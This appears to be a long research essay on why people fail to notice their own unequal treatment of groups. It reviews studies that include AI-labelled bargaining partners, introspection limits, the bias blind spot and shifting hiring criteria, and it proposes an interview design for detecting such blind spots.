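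People can remember being more generous than they were and still know that they fell short of their own standard. Someone who thinks 40% is fair, gives 20% and remembers giving 25% still knows she gave too little. The same can happen when she gives to two groups. Suppose the player who gave 3.1 units to insiders and 2.5 to outsiders remembers giving 3.4 and 2.8. She has exaggerated her generosity, but she still remembers a gap of 0.6. To miss the gap, she would have to exaggerate what she gave to outsiders more than what she gave to insiders. This is possible, as outsiders are the people she treated worse, but Carlson and colleagues' experiments do not test it.

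### Questionnaires after games with AI partners

Godazgar and colleagues asked players about the Human and AI labels after the bargaining game in which partners labelled AI received lower offers. Players' awareness of the labels averaged 5.52 on a six-point scale. The average is high partly because the researchers had already excluded players who could not say which label each opponent had. It also measures only awareness of the labels, so players could score highly without realising that they offered less to an AI opponent.

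When asked whether they had changed their strategy because of the labels, players gave an average answer of 3.81, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 3.5. Their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.69, close to the 1.71 that would result if equal numbers of players had chosen each of the six answers. So there were clearly many players who thought they had changed their strategy and many who thought they had not.

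The players who said they had not changed their strategy might have a blind spot, but we can't tell from this question. They could have taken "strategy" to mean whom they approached first or how long they held out, rather than how much they offered. About a third of the players who saw an AI label faced two AI opponents, so they had no human opponent to treat differently. Most importantly, the researchers report averages and do not compare each player's answer with that player's own offers. Perhaps the players who denied changing their strategy were right because they offered both opponents the same amount.

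Godazgar and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers should be able to check whether players who faced one opponent of each kind, and who firmly denied changing their strategy, still offered the AI less. If they did, that would be good evidence that some players were wrong about themselves. It would not show that they had broken a principle, because the questionnaire asked whether players preferred fair outcomes to high payoffs (the average was 4.29) but not whether they thought an AI was entitled to a fair outcome.

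Asking people about their general attitudes to AI is a poor substitute for asking about specific choices. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, participants made judgements about dots on a screen, then gave more resources to another agent if it had made the same judgement. They showed similar favouritism whether the agent was a human or an AI, and their attitudes towards AI were not significantly related to how they divided the resources.

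After a group cooperation experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, players rated their teammates about equally fair and trustworthy whether or not the group included a supposed AI. Players with an AI teammate agreed slightly less that they had adjusted to what the group expected of them, and they saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate. Labelling a teammate as an AI did not predict how much people contributed, so there was little unequal treatment for them to overlook. But their answers suggest that someone can think of an AI as a tool and still cooperate with it normally.

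### What people say about an AI with a racial label

In *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI*, Dulam and Dancy (2025) found a mismatch between how people played a game and what they wrote afterwards. They recruited 1,008 people in the United States and analysed the results of 935. Each participant worked with an AI partner to trap a pig on a small grid. They earned 25 points for catching it or 5 for giving up and leaving by an exit, and lost a point for every move. The researchers told most participants that the AI had learned by observing either Black or white people, and also showed some of them a photograph. A control group was told nothing about race. Every partner actually ran the same simple path-finding program.

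After the game, participants described their strategy and their partner, and rated the partner's intelligence from 0 to 100. Two researchers sorted the written answers into seven categories, such as "AI cooperated with Human" and "AI worked against Human". Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.73, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

Dulam and Dancy expected people with higher scores to rate their AI partner as more intelligent. Scores and ratings correlated at r > 0.5 among white participants whose partner was shown with one of the two photographs of Black people, and more weakly in several other conditions. Black participants rated the AI highly whatever they scored. White participants did well in the control condition, but more of them wrote that the AI had worked against them there than in the other conditions.

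These results do not show that these participants were unaware of how they had treated their partner. Their scores depended on skill as well as cooperation, because they lost a point for every wasted move. Each participant met only one AI, so nobody could treat two partners differently. The questions about the AI covered what it was like, not whether its racial label had affected participants' choices.

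The answers are more informative about how a label affects what people think they saw. Dulam and Dancy conclude that all groups of participants had the most favourable opinion of the AI with a white label, although white participants described the one with a Black label as cooperative marginally more often. Someone who sees the same behaviour as less helpful because of a label, and becomes less helpful in return, may sincerely say she was only responding to her partner's behaviour. But Dulam and Dancy point out that people may also have kept negative feelings to themselves, and a questionnaire can't easily distinguish that from a sincere answer.

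### Interviews about whether a decision was one's own

Interviews give people more room to explain themselves. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) studied how other people and AI influence moral decisions. Their 165 participants considered 18 dilemmas, like the trolley problem, about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants were on a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer. Others heard a synthetic voice, which they took to be an AI, give an answer with or without a short moral justification. A control group answered alone. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against the usual view.

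The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and more than the AI that gave none. But when Venerina and colleagues compared what participants said aloud with what they wrote on a private form, they found that 56% of the spoken answers in the group with human actors did not match the written ones. The figure was 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that did not.

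Many participants in the human group therefore seem to have knowingly said something they did not believe. From the spoken answers alone, the researchers could not have distinguished them from people who had really changed their minds. An interviewer who asks a player whether she treated two groups alike has the same problem. The low figure for the AI that gave reasons suggests that participants in that group meant what they said, though some may have written the same answer simply to be consistent with what they had just said aloud.

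Venerina and colleagues then interviewed 20 people from each of the three groups, but had to discard three recordings. They asked participants whether the final decisions had felt like their own. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons admitted that there had been "something of a hint" but added, "I felt that the authorship was mine". Another described the AI as "a confirmation" and thought choosing would have been harder without it. A participant who had heard the AI's answers without reasons said, "I am unquestionably superior to AI."

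We can't tell from this whether any particular participant was mistaken. The comparison between groups shows that the AI's reasons influenced some people, but the researchers did not record what each person would have answered without them. The first participant might have reached the same decision alone. A person can also be persuaded by an argument and still, without contradiction, regard the decision as their own. Venerina and colleagues present the interviews as illustrations, not as a systematic analysis, which seems right.

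### Why a sincere explanation can be wrong

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They distinguished between being unaware of something that influenced a response, being unaware of the response, and being unaware that one affected the other. A player might not notice which group her partner belongs to, might notice but not realise that she is giving less, or might know both and still not realise that she gives less because of the group.

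In one well-known demonstration, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions with a theory about what usually causes that kind of choice. Quality is a plausible reason for choosing stockings and position is not, so people mention quality. Their answer can still be right if the real cause happens to be plausible. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, people read a job applicant's file, judged her, and then said which facts about her had influenced them. Their answers closely resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only heard about the kinds of facts involved.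 The participants were accurate about what had affected their judgement of her intelligence, where good grades are an obvious influence, but mostly not about their other judgements.

A player who believes in equal treatment and thinks of herself as fair will not find her partner's group a plausible reason for her choices. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, she will sincerely say that the group made no difference, whether or not it did. An unbiased player would say the same, so researchers can learn very little from the denial alone.

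Experiments on "choice blindness" show that people can even explain choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons for the choice, and sometimes mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

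Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did something similar with moral opinions in 2012. They surveyed 160 people and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements each person had rated. When the participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of their original answer. So giving a reason fluently and confidently does not show that it influenced the choice. An interviewer should also be careful about a principle that a player first states after the game, because she might have come up with it to make sense of what she did.

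Neither line of research shows that people are always wrong about their reasons. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that their participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. It also objects to the comparison with outside observers. A stranger could guess that a woman took an umbrella because it was raining, but that doesn't mean the woman was guessing when she gave the same reason. Other critics reanalysed the experiment with the job applicant and found that participants had some access to their own reasons.

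In a more constructive reply in 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are paying attention to if they think aloud during a task or answer very soon afterwards. Reports become unreliable when the researcher asks about something people never attended to, waits too long, or asks a general question that people can answer only by inference. On this view, people in the stockings study had not been thinking about position, so they had nothing to report and had to work out an answer.

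Their account suggests asking a player what she was thinking just after she sets an amount, when she may be able to answer. She is much less likely to know whether group membership affected her average over twenty rounds. Even an accurate report of her thoughts can miss this influence, because group membership can affect how deserving a partner seems to her without her ever thinking about it.

### Long interviews reveal more about traits than decisions

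A longer interview will not necessarily help. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking about ten areas of their lives and following up on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about situations in which values conflict, some based on dictator games. Another model read the interviews and tried to predict these answers.

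With the interviews, the model predicted a person's answers correctly about 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants would have been right 40.7% of the time. Follow-up questions tailored to the person worked no better than fixed ones. The interviews did help the model identify people's Myers–Briggs personality types, raising its success rate from 33% to 54%.

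To check whether the model had failed to use what people had said, Su and colleagues had a second AI system examine the wrong predictions on 17 of the questions. In 85% of these cases, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. People had described what they were like, but not how they would decide between two particular options. The study is small, and the interviews took place before the decisions and did not ask about them. Still, it suggests that an interviewer who wants to know whether a player favoured her own group should ask about the game rather than whether she is a fair person.

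### A stronger interview

Each of these studies leaves out something that another includes, and a researcher could combine their methods into a single interview with six steps.

Some days before the game, the researcher records each player's principle by asking what each kind of partner should receive, including an AI if the game has one. The question should be specific, because someone who says that everyone deserves equal treatment may still think it fair to reward a group that does more work on average. Gagnon and Nosenzo found that people disagree about this. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used a helpful format, in which people rate how socially appropriate each possible division is. But players should rate what they themselves think is right, because someone can know a social norm without accepting it. Stating a principle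 may make people behave more fairly, so the researcher should ask a random half of the players only after the game.

**2. The player divides money in a dictator game.** The researcher randomly assigns each partner's group and presents the partners one at a time. Including about 44 partners from each group gives a good chance of detecting the 0.6-unit gap in the earlier example.

Immediately after a few of the rounds, and again at the end, the researcher asks an open question about how the player decided what to give. The researcher waits until later to ask whether the partner's group made a difference and whether both groups received the same. Players answer in private, and two people who have not seen the players' choices sort the answers into categories.

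**4. Pay for an accurate estimate.** The player estimates her average gift to each group, and earns more the closer she gets. For example, she might receive £2, less £1 for every unit of error in each estimate. If she knows that she gave 3.1 and 2.5 but claims to have given 2.8 to both, she loses 60p. She may accept that loss to look fair, so the researcher should offer some players much larger bonuses. The researcher could also ask for average gifts across a division nobody cares about, such as odd and even rounds, to find out how well players remember their averages in general.

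**5. The player sees her record.** It lists what she gave to each group and how often an unbiased player would show a gap at least as large by chance. Such a gap would occur in about 18% of sessions with ten partners from each group, but in only about 0.5% of sessions with 44. Without that information, a player who calls her gap a coincidence may well be right.

After the game, the researcher asks the player whether her record surprises her, what she thinks explains it, and whether it is consistent with the principle she stated at the start. People can be lenient with themselves when they answer. *Students view the same behaviors they've engaged in as racist* (Dolan, 2019) describes research in which students judged others to be more racist than themselves, even when they had done the same things. A player might therefore accept that her record is accurate and still see nothing wrong with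 it.

For players who really did treat the groups differently, the main patterns would look like this:

| | Principle before the game | Account after the game | Paid estimate | Response to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Principled distinction** | The groups should get different amounts | Gives the same distinction as a reason | Shows the gap | Expected it and defends it |
| **Lying** | The groups should get the same | Says they got the same | Shows the gap, especially when the bonus is large | Changes her story or admits it |
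| **Ignorance** | The groups should get the same | Says they got the same | Shows little or no gap, even when the bonus is large | Surprised, or disputes the numbers |

A fairness blind spot should produce the third pattern. The paid estimate is the most useful part, because players who are lying and players who are unaware of what they did may give the same answers until they are paid for accuracy. It isn't conclusive, because a larger bonus could also make an honest player think harder and remember better. Each player's estimates will also be imprecise, so the researcher can be more confident about how common each pattern is than about any one person.

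Some players would fit none of these patterns. One might endorse equal treatment, readily admit that she broke that principle by favouring her own group, and feel bad about it. Another might correctly estimate that she gave outsiders less but put it down to tiredness or to the order of the rounds. If she is sincere, she is wrong only about the cause, which is the last of the three kinds of unawareness that Nisbett and Wilson described. She has a fairness blind spot too, even though her estimates look like those of someone who is lying. Unlike the liar, she would report the gap before any money depended on it.

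The hardest case to interpret is a player who endorses equal treatment before the game and defends a distinction only after seeing her record. She may have held that view all along without thinking to mention it, or she may have made it up on the spot, as people did when they defended moral opinions that were not their own. The researcher could bring her back some weeks later and ask her to apply the distinction to new pairs of partners, including some where it would cost her own group money. If she still applies it, she probably means it, though she may have adopted it only when she saw her record.

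## Why people see bias in others but not in themselves

A player who denies favouring her own group may readily believe that other players favour theirs. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, the tendency to rate oneself as less biased than other people. It differs from a fairness blind spot because a person can have it without having treated anyone unequally.

Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Participants read a short description of a bias, then rate how strongly they show it and how strongly the average person does. The score for each bias is

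score = rating of the average person − rating of oneself

and a person's overall score is the average across all the biases. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, used a set of 14 biases that includes two about groups. One is in-group favouritism, described as an unconscious tendency to be less generous to people of a different race. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants in the United States and Canada gave the average respondent 4.48 and themselves 3.98, a score of 0.50. For stereotyping, they gave the average respondent 4.60 and themselves 3.83. Their ratings of themselves were close to the middle of the scale, so most of them did not think they were free of bias. They thought they had less of it.

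### The original studies and a replication

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students how prone they were to eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students rated themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. They could have been right, since students at a selective university may be less prone to some of these biases than most Americans. The researchers therefore asked 30 students from the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, at 5.05 to 5.85, and statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport also rated themselves less biased than the other travellers.

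The 30 students did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, fear of public speaking or over-optimistic deadlines. Pronin and colleagues had expected this, because people usually notice these failings in themselves. But 30 people are too few to rule out a small difference. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated the survey with 969 people in the United States and Hong Kong in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021). They found a large gap between how people rated themselves and others on the eight biases (d = 1.00), and a smaller one on the three other failings (d = 0.34). So people also seem to flatter themselves about faults they can see, though to a lesser degree.

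Pronin and colleagues also asked people about judgements they had just made. In one experiment, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and were asked how objective measures would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too generously. Some of the others were probably right. If the traits are spread evenly around the average, about 45 of the 91 students really were better than average, so at least 33 had overrated themselves and at least 14 of those did not admit it.

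The other experiment avoids this difficulty. Twenty pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the experimenter randomly told one member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student told they had done well considered the test more valid than their partner did. Students in these pairs then rated how much their own score had influenced their opinion of the test, and how much their partner's score had influenced their partner's opinion, on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they gave their partners 4.30 and themselves 3.57. Since the scores were random, there is no reason why partners should have been more biased on average. But nearly all of the gap came from students who had been told they did well, who gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. Those who had been told they did badly gave 3.60 and 3.40. Apparently,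 people are quicker to suspect bias when someone who did badly on a test criticizes it than when someone who did well praises it.

### The introspection illusion

One explanation is that people use different evidence for themselves and for others. When the player with twenty partners asks herself whether she favoured her own group, she searches her memory for a wish to do so. She remembers thinking about round numbers and fairness but finds no ill will towards outsiders, so she concludes that she was unbiased. But if this kind of bias works without a conscious motive, she would have found the same thing whether or not she was biased.

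She can't search another player's mind, and if he said that he had tried to be fair, she might not believe him. She therefore looks at what he did, and at what she knows about people in general, such as that they tend to favour their own side. If he gave insiders 3.1 units and outsiders 2.5, she may well call him biased, although her own record is identical. (With only twenty gifts to go on, she could be wrong about him too.)

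Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, calls excessive trust in one's own introspection the introspection illusion. It implies that people should admit to being biased in general more readily than to bias in a judgement they have just made, because they have more thoughts to examine when the judgement is recent. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, tested this with 99 students at Cornell. Some predicted how likely they were, compared with other students, to live past 80, get lung cancer and so on. Others saw a fellow student's predictions, or only imagined the predictions that they or the average student would make. Participants saw the least wishful thinking in predictions they had actually made.

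The students also seemed to judge their own predictions by a different standard. They saw more bias in another student's predictions the further these were from what people would normally expect (r = 0.45), but not in their own (r = −0.01). In a second experiment, in which students rated their own traits, the correlations were 0.39 for another student's ratings and 0.09 for their own. Each correlation comes from only about 25 to 30 people, so neither experiment alone clearly shows that the standards differ, though the difference was in the same direction in both.

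A player interviewed after a game can say that everybody is biased, herself included, and still insist that group membership didn't affect what she gave in that game.

Pronin and Kugler tested the explanation more directly in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007). They asked participants how much they had tried to "get inside" a person's head to find biased motives, and how much they had considered how people generally behave. Participants relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behaviour when judging others.

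When judging bias, people seem to give their own thoughts more weight than other people's, beyond what easier access would explain. Pronin reports that the blind spot persisted even when participants had detailed access to another person's thoughts. Participants also said that looking inward was more informative about their own bias than about someone else's. This is partly reasonable, since a stranger may lie about their motives. But even an honest account will leave out a bias that the person isn't conscious of.

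When participants learned about the limits of introspection, the blind spot disappeared. This is probably the best evidence for the introspection explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect went away. But participants could easily guess from the lesson what the researchers wanted to hear, so it may have changed their answers more than their beliefs.

Mandel and colleagues found weaker support for the introspection explanation when they put similar questions to 404 people. Even when judging themselves, participants said they had relied more on general behaviour (4.67 on a seven-point scale) than on introspection (4.38). The difference was a little larger when they judged others (4.80 and 4.35), as the explanation predicts. But people who favoured introspection more for themselves than for others had only slightly larger blind spots (r = 0.11), a correlation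 that accounts for about 1% of the variation in blind spots.

All of these questions about method ask people to report how they reached a judgement, and Nisbett and Wilson's work gives good reason to doubt that people can. The weak correlation may therefore be due to a poor measure, and so may the stronger result that Pronin and Kugler got by asking such questions.

### Self-esteem and seeing the world "as it is"

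A simpler explanation is that bias is unflattering and people like to think well of themselves. For the airport survey, Pronin and colleagues had six raters judge how unflattering each of 16 biases is, and how aware people eventually become of having shown it. Travellers claimed to be less prone than others to the more unflattering biases, but not to the less unflattering ones. They also claimed to be less prone to biases that are hard to notice, but not to easily noticed ones.

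These two patterns are hard to separate because the more embarrassing biases were often also harder to notice (r = 0.49). Pronin and colleagues suggest that the two factors reinforce each other, but their correlations seem to support a bigger role for self-esteem than they gave it. The advantage that travellers claimed correlated at 0.70 with how embarrassing a bias was and at −0.42 with how noticeable it was. Holding the other factor constant shrinks the first correlation only to about 0.62, but the second to about −0.12. With 16 biases, this evidence is only suggestive.

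Self-esteem can't easily explain all of this, though. Ehrlinger and colleagues found that people were more willing to admit being biased in general than to admit bias in a particular set of predictions, but someone who wanted to look good would have as much reason to deny one as the other.

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, add a third source, naive realism, the conviction that one sees things as they really are. People with this conviction expect other reasonable people who have the same information to agree with them. If others still disagree, they conclude that something must be distorting those people's view. Pronin describes a study in which American students considered possible responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The more another student's opinion differed from their own, the more biased they thought that student was.

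Kubota and Phelps suggested that race affects how fair an offer looks. Naive realism would also make this kind of bias hard to notice, because a responder would see the unfairness as a fact about the offer.

People also tend to think that belonging to a group gives their own side insight and makes the other side biased. Ehrlinger and colleagues asked 79 students to imagine a student panel advising on whether their university should consider ethnicity in admissions. Participants marked on a line whether a panel member's ethnicity would help or hinder them in seeing the issue clearly, with negative numbers meaning that it would hinder:

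| | White panel member | Minority panel member |
|---|---|---|
| **White participants** | 0.53 | −1.89 |
| **Minority participants** | −2.40 | 2.86 |

Introspection doesn't easily explain this result, since nobody can look into the mind of an imaginary panel member. Ehrlinger and colleagues suggest that participants used their own thoughts as a guide to what someone from their own group would think. Ordinary in-group favouritism would produce the same pattern. Some of these participants may also have been right, because people affected by a policy often know things about it that others don't.

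### Sexism, racism and other social biases

Most of this research concerns biases such as wishful thinking rather than the unequal treatment of groups. In *Bias in bias recognition*, Wang and Jeon (2020) studied something closer to discrimination. They gave 1,004 people 16 everyday choices, such as whether to take an ageing parent to a neurologist called Tom or one called Emily, both highly recommended. Half predicted their own choices and half predicted another person's, by dividing 100% between the two options.

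Participants expected other people to make the biased choice more often than they would themselves. The gap was largest for social class (d = 0.60), followed by sexism (d = 0.44), ageism (d = 0.43) and racism (d = 0.20). It is unclear why the gap was smallest for racism, but only names indicated ethnicity in those scenarios, so some participants may not have noticed it.

On average, participants predicted that they would favor the biased option themselves by about 4 percentage points, roughly a 52–48 split. They predicted that other people would favor it by 11 to 16 points, depending on the participant's age.

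The gap appeared among men and women and across levels of education and ethnic groups, though some ethnic groups were small, with only 20 to 35 people making each kind of prediction. It was larger among the older half of the sample (those above about 32). In predictions about themselves, the two halves gave almost the same lead, 4.2 points for the older half and 4.5 for the younger, but in predictions about others the leads were 16.4 and 11.0 points. Wang and Jeon had not predicted an age difference and found none in a similar experiment about the influence of people's existing opinions, so the difference may not replicate.

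*Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* (2023), a review, reports that the blind spot begins in childhood and appears across cultures. Elashi and Mills, who studied it in children in 2015, describe its development as "increasing skepticism towards others". Perhaps people of all ages think fairly well of themselves but come to trust others less as they grow up.

The gap was also wider among people who agreed more strongly with claims such as "many people are sexist". This is only a correlation, but it suggests that someone can learn a lot about discrimination and apply it only to other people.

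In another experiment, Wang and Jeon had people predict their own reactions and another person's side by side, in situations where the two had different prior opinions. The gap disappeared, with average bias ratings of 1.11 for themselves and 1.14 for the other person. Participants who made predictions about two other people rated them 1.46 and 1.30. Wang and Jeon conclude that the comparison made people less suspicious of others, not more critical of themselves. That seems plausible, but no participants judged only themselves, so the experiment can't show whether self-ratings changed. The situations did not involve sexism or racism, and a method that works by making people more trusting would not help a player find her own bias.

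### What a score says about a person

People who rate themselves as less biased than average can be right. In the earlier example of 1,000 players, 300 gave insiders 2 units more than outsiders and 700 treated both groups equally, so the average gap was 0.6. If every player rated herself and the average player with perfect accuracy, the 700 would each have a bias blind spot score of 0.6 and the other 300 a score of −1.4. Most players would correctly say they were less biased than average. This is a realistic possibility, given the evidence that a minority of people do much of the discriminating.

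The average score is more informative. With accurate ratings it would be

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−1.4) = 0

so an average clearly above zero suggests that some people are wrong, provided they are comparing themselves with the group they belong to and use the scale in the same way for both ratings. It does not show whether they think too well of themselves or too badly of others. People do sometimes think too badly of others. Pronin describes an experiment in which payment made no difference to students' own plans to give blood, but they expected it to affect their peers.

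The questionnaire itself may also produce some of the gap. Before rating anyone, participants read that people in general show a certain bias, sometimes with a mention of extensive research. They may then give the average person a high rating because they believe this description, which tells them much less about themselves. Mandel and colleagues reasoned that, if so, ratings of others should vary less than self-ratings and more often be above the midpoint of the scale. Both predictions held. In their first experiment, 74% of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint, but only 50% gave themselves one.

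Mandel and colleagues think this explanation did best of the three they tested, but their evidence also fits other explanations. A real blind spot would also push ratings of others above self-ratings, and people might agree about the average person because none of them knows much about that person. A better test would change the description, for instance by telling some participants that the bias is rare. Wang and Jeon's results also show that the description can't fully explain the effect, because their participants saw more sexism in others than in themselves without first reading that people are sexist.

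Mandel and colleagues also tested whether people with large blind spots are less biased, and rejected the idea. People who did better on a reasoning test had slightly larger blind spots (r = 0.20). But when participants completed tasks designed to reveal six of the biases, those with larger blind spots were less prone to only one, the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone colours other judgements about them. The tasks could not measure any one person's bias well, because each participant saw only one of two versions of a task and the bias was the difference between the groups who saw each version. None of the tasks involved treating members of different social groups unequally.

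Pronin mentions research in which people who claimed to be more objective sometimes showed more racial or gender bias. So a favourable opinion of oneself can go with more bias, less, or neither, and researchers can't use self-ratings in place of a record of what people did.

The score can also miss a fairness blind spot. A player who thinks hardly anyone discriminates might give both herself and the average player a 1. Her score would be zero, meaning no bias blind spot, even if she gave outsiders 0.6 units less in every session. Conversely, one of the 700 players who treated both groups the same might show a bias blind spot by giving herself a 2 and everybody else a 5.

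## Experiments in which the stated reason changes with the person judged

Someone who can give a good reason for each of her choices has little cause to suspect herself of bias. Suppose a manager is choosing between a man with a better degree and a woman with more experience. She picks the man and says the job needs a good degree. A month later she has a similar vacancy, but this time the man has more experience and the woman has the better degree. She picks the man again and says nothing can replace experience. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but the two together suggest that she wanted to hire a man. She may never compare them and notice this.

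Few people face the same choice twice with the groups reversed, so researchers usually give the two versions to different people. If evaluators care more about degrees when a man has the better one than when a woman does, gender has affected their standards, even though no evaluator has contradicted herself. As with the average gap in a money game, researchers can't tell from this which evaluators were biased or whether they knew.

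### Redefining what the job requires

In 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a candidate for police chief called either Michael or Michelle. Some participants read about a streetwise candidate, who was tough and had worked in rough neighbourhoods but lacked formal education. Others read about a well-educated candidate with little street experience. Participants also rated how important each quality was for success in the job.

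Participants saw the same strengths and weaknesses in two job applicants, Michael and Michelle, but weighed them differently. They rated education as more important when Michael had it than when he lacked it, but did not do the same for Michelle. When the job was professor of women's studies, they adjusted the criteria to favour the woman. The bias disappeared among participants who committed to criteria beforehand, which suggests that the shifting criteria helped cause the bias and were not just an excuse for it.

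Shifting the criteria is different from seeing Michelle as less tough than Michael when their files are the same. An evaluator who shifts her criteria can describe both candidates accurately, so checking her descriptions for mistakes won't reveal the bias.

Uhlmann and Cohen also found that people who shifted the criteria in a man's favour considered themselves more objective. That makes some sense, since they had picked someone who met a criterion. In 2007, they tested whether feeling objective can increase bias. They led some participants to think about their own objectivity before judging a candidate, and these participants relied more on their sexist beliefs and on stereotypes that the researchers had just brought to mind. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, in *Creative destruction in science* (2020), describe the possible state of mind as "I think it, therefore it's true".

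In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) use the word "casuistry" for justifying a biased choice with a more acceptable criterion. In one of their six experiments, male students chose between two applicants for a construction company job, one with more education and the other with more experience. When the files did not reveal gender, 76% chose the better-educated applicant. When the files did reveal it, 75% chose the better-educated applicant if that was the man, and 43% if it was the woman. About half the students called education the most important criterion when the man had more of it, compared with 22% when the woman did.

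The version without gender shows what students preferred when they had nothing to justify. Students usually judged by education, including when it favoured the man, and departed from that standard mainly when it favoured the woman.

The other experiments covered college admissions as well as hiring, and race as well as gender. In some of them, people favoured a group they did not belong to, so people can use casuistry to justify preferences other than in-group favouritism. For example, a white student who wants to admit a Black applicant can decide that whatever the applicant is good at matters most.

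Norton and colleagues argue that this reasoning makes people appear unbiased "to both others and themselves". It is easier to see how it would convince others. A student who knew he wanted a man would also have written "education" or "experience" on the form, so the stated reasons can't show that he had fooled himself.

### A replication with the opposite result

Uhlmann and Cohen's original samples were small. Tierney and colleagues, including Uhlmann, ran a much larger experiment that combined materials from the 2005 and 2007 studies, and the main results did not replicate. Men evaluating candidates for police chief favoured the women, especially after the researchers made them feel objective. Female evaluators had no consistent preference. The candidate's gender had no overall effect on the criteria, but people who considered themselves highly objective shifted the criteria in favour of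 female candidates.

Attitudes may have changed in the more than 15 years since the original experiments. Participants may also have guessed the study's purpose. Those who had taken part in a similar study before and those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs tended to favour women. Tierney and colleagues lean towards the explanation that men were trying not to look sexist, because other research finds that men worry more than women about looking sexist but support feminism less.

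One result partly fit the original theory. Men whose self-image the researchers had threatened were less favourable to female candidates than were men whose self-image they had boosted, but still did not prefer male candidates. Tierney and colleagues call their attempt to explain all the results together "highly speculative".

The 2005 study is therefore poor evidence about how people now treat women who apply for such jobs. People who feel objective may still fit their criteria to a candidate's gender, since some participants seem to have done so in favour of women, and evaluators can be unaware of that bias too. But the original theory predicted a bias towards men. If it can explain a bias in either direction after the fact, it predicts very little, and the new pattern still needs to be replicated.

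Tierney and colleagues also re-examined an experiment on wishful thinking that Anthony Bastardi, Uhlmann and Lee Ross reported in 2011. In that experiment, people who believed that home care was better for children but expected to use day care approved of whichever research method made day care look harmless. In a larger experiment by Charles Ebersole, people in the same position approved of the method that supported what they already believed, not what they hoped. If hiring works in the same way, an evaluator may shift her criteria because she expects men to be better police chiefs, without wishing to favour them. That would make the bias even harder to find by introspection.

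### Choices with an innocent explanation

People can shift their criteria because most decisions have several plausible reasons, and an observer can't tell which one led to the decision. Psychologists call this attributional ambiguity. The person who made the decision may not be able to tell either.

In 1979, Melvin Snyder and colleagues invited people to watch a film in one of two viewing areas. Someone was already sitting in each area, and one of the two wore a leg brace. When both areas showed the same film, 58% of participants sat with the person wearing the brace. When the films were different, only 17% did. The researchers varied which film played in which area, so a general preference for one of the films can't explain the result.

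With the same film in both areas, a participant who avoided the person with the brace had no obvious excuse. With different films, they could say that they wanted to see the other one. If the films alone had determined where people sat, about half would have sat in each area, but 83% sat away from the person with the brace. On the simplest reading, 50% would have sat there anyway and the other 33% were avoiding the disability. So about 60% of those who sat away could truthfully have given the film as their reason, and nobody could have distinguished them from the others by where they sat. The experiment was small, so these proportions are rough.

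John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner built a theory of racial discrimination on a similar idea. They use the term "aversive racism" for the attitude of people who sincerely support equality and consider themselves unprejudiced, but have negative feelings about Black people, such as unease, that they do not acknowledge. The theory predicts that these people will treat a Black candidate fairly when the right decision is obvious, because discriminating would threaten their view of themselves. It also predicts that they will discriminate when the right decision is unclear and they can attribute their choice to something other than race.

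Dovidio and Gaertner tested this by asking about 200 white students, some in the late 1980s and others ten years later, whether to recommend a candidate for a job as a peer counsellor. The percentages who recommended each kind of candidate were:

| Candidate's record | White candidate | Black candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 85% | 91% |
| **Borderline** | 76% | 45% |
| **Weak** | 6% | 13% |

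On a questionnaire, the second group of students expressed less prejudice than the first, but their recommendations showed much the same bias. Only about 30 students judged each kind of candidate, so the 31-point gap for borderline candidates is imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 8 to 54 points.

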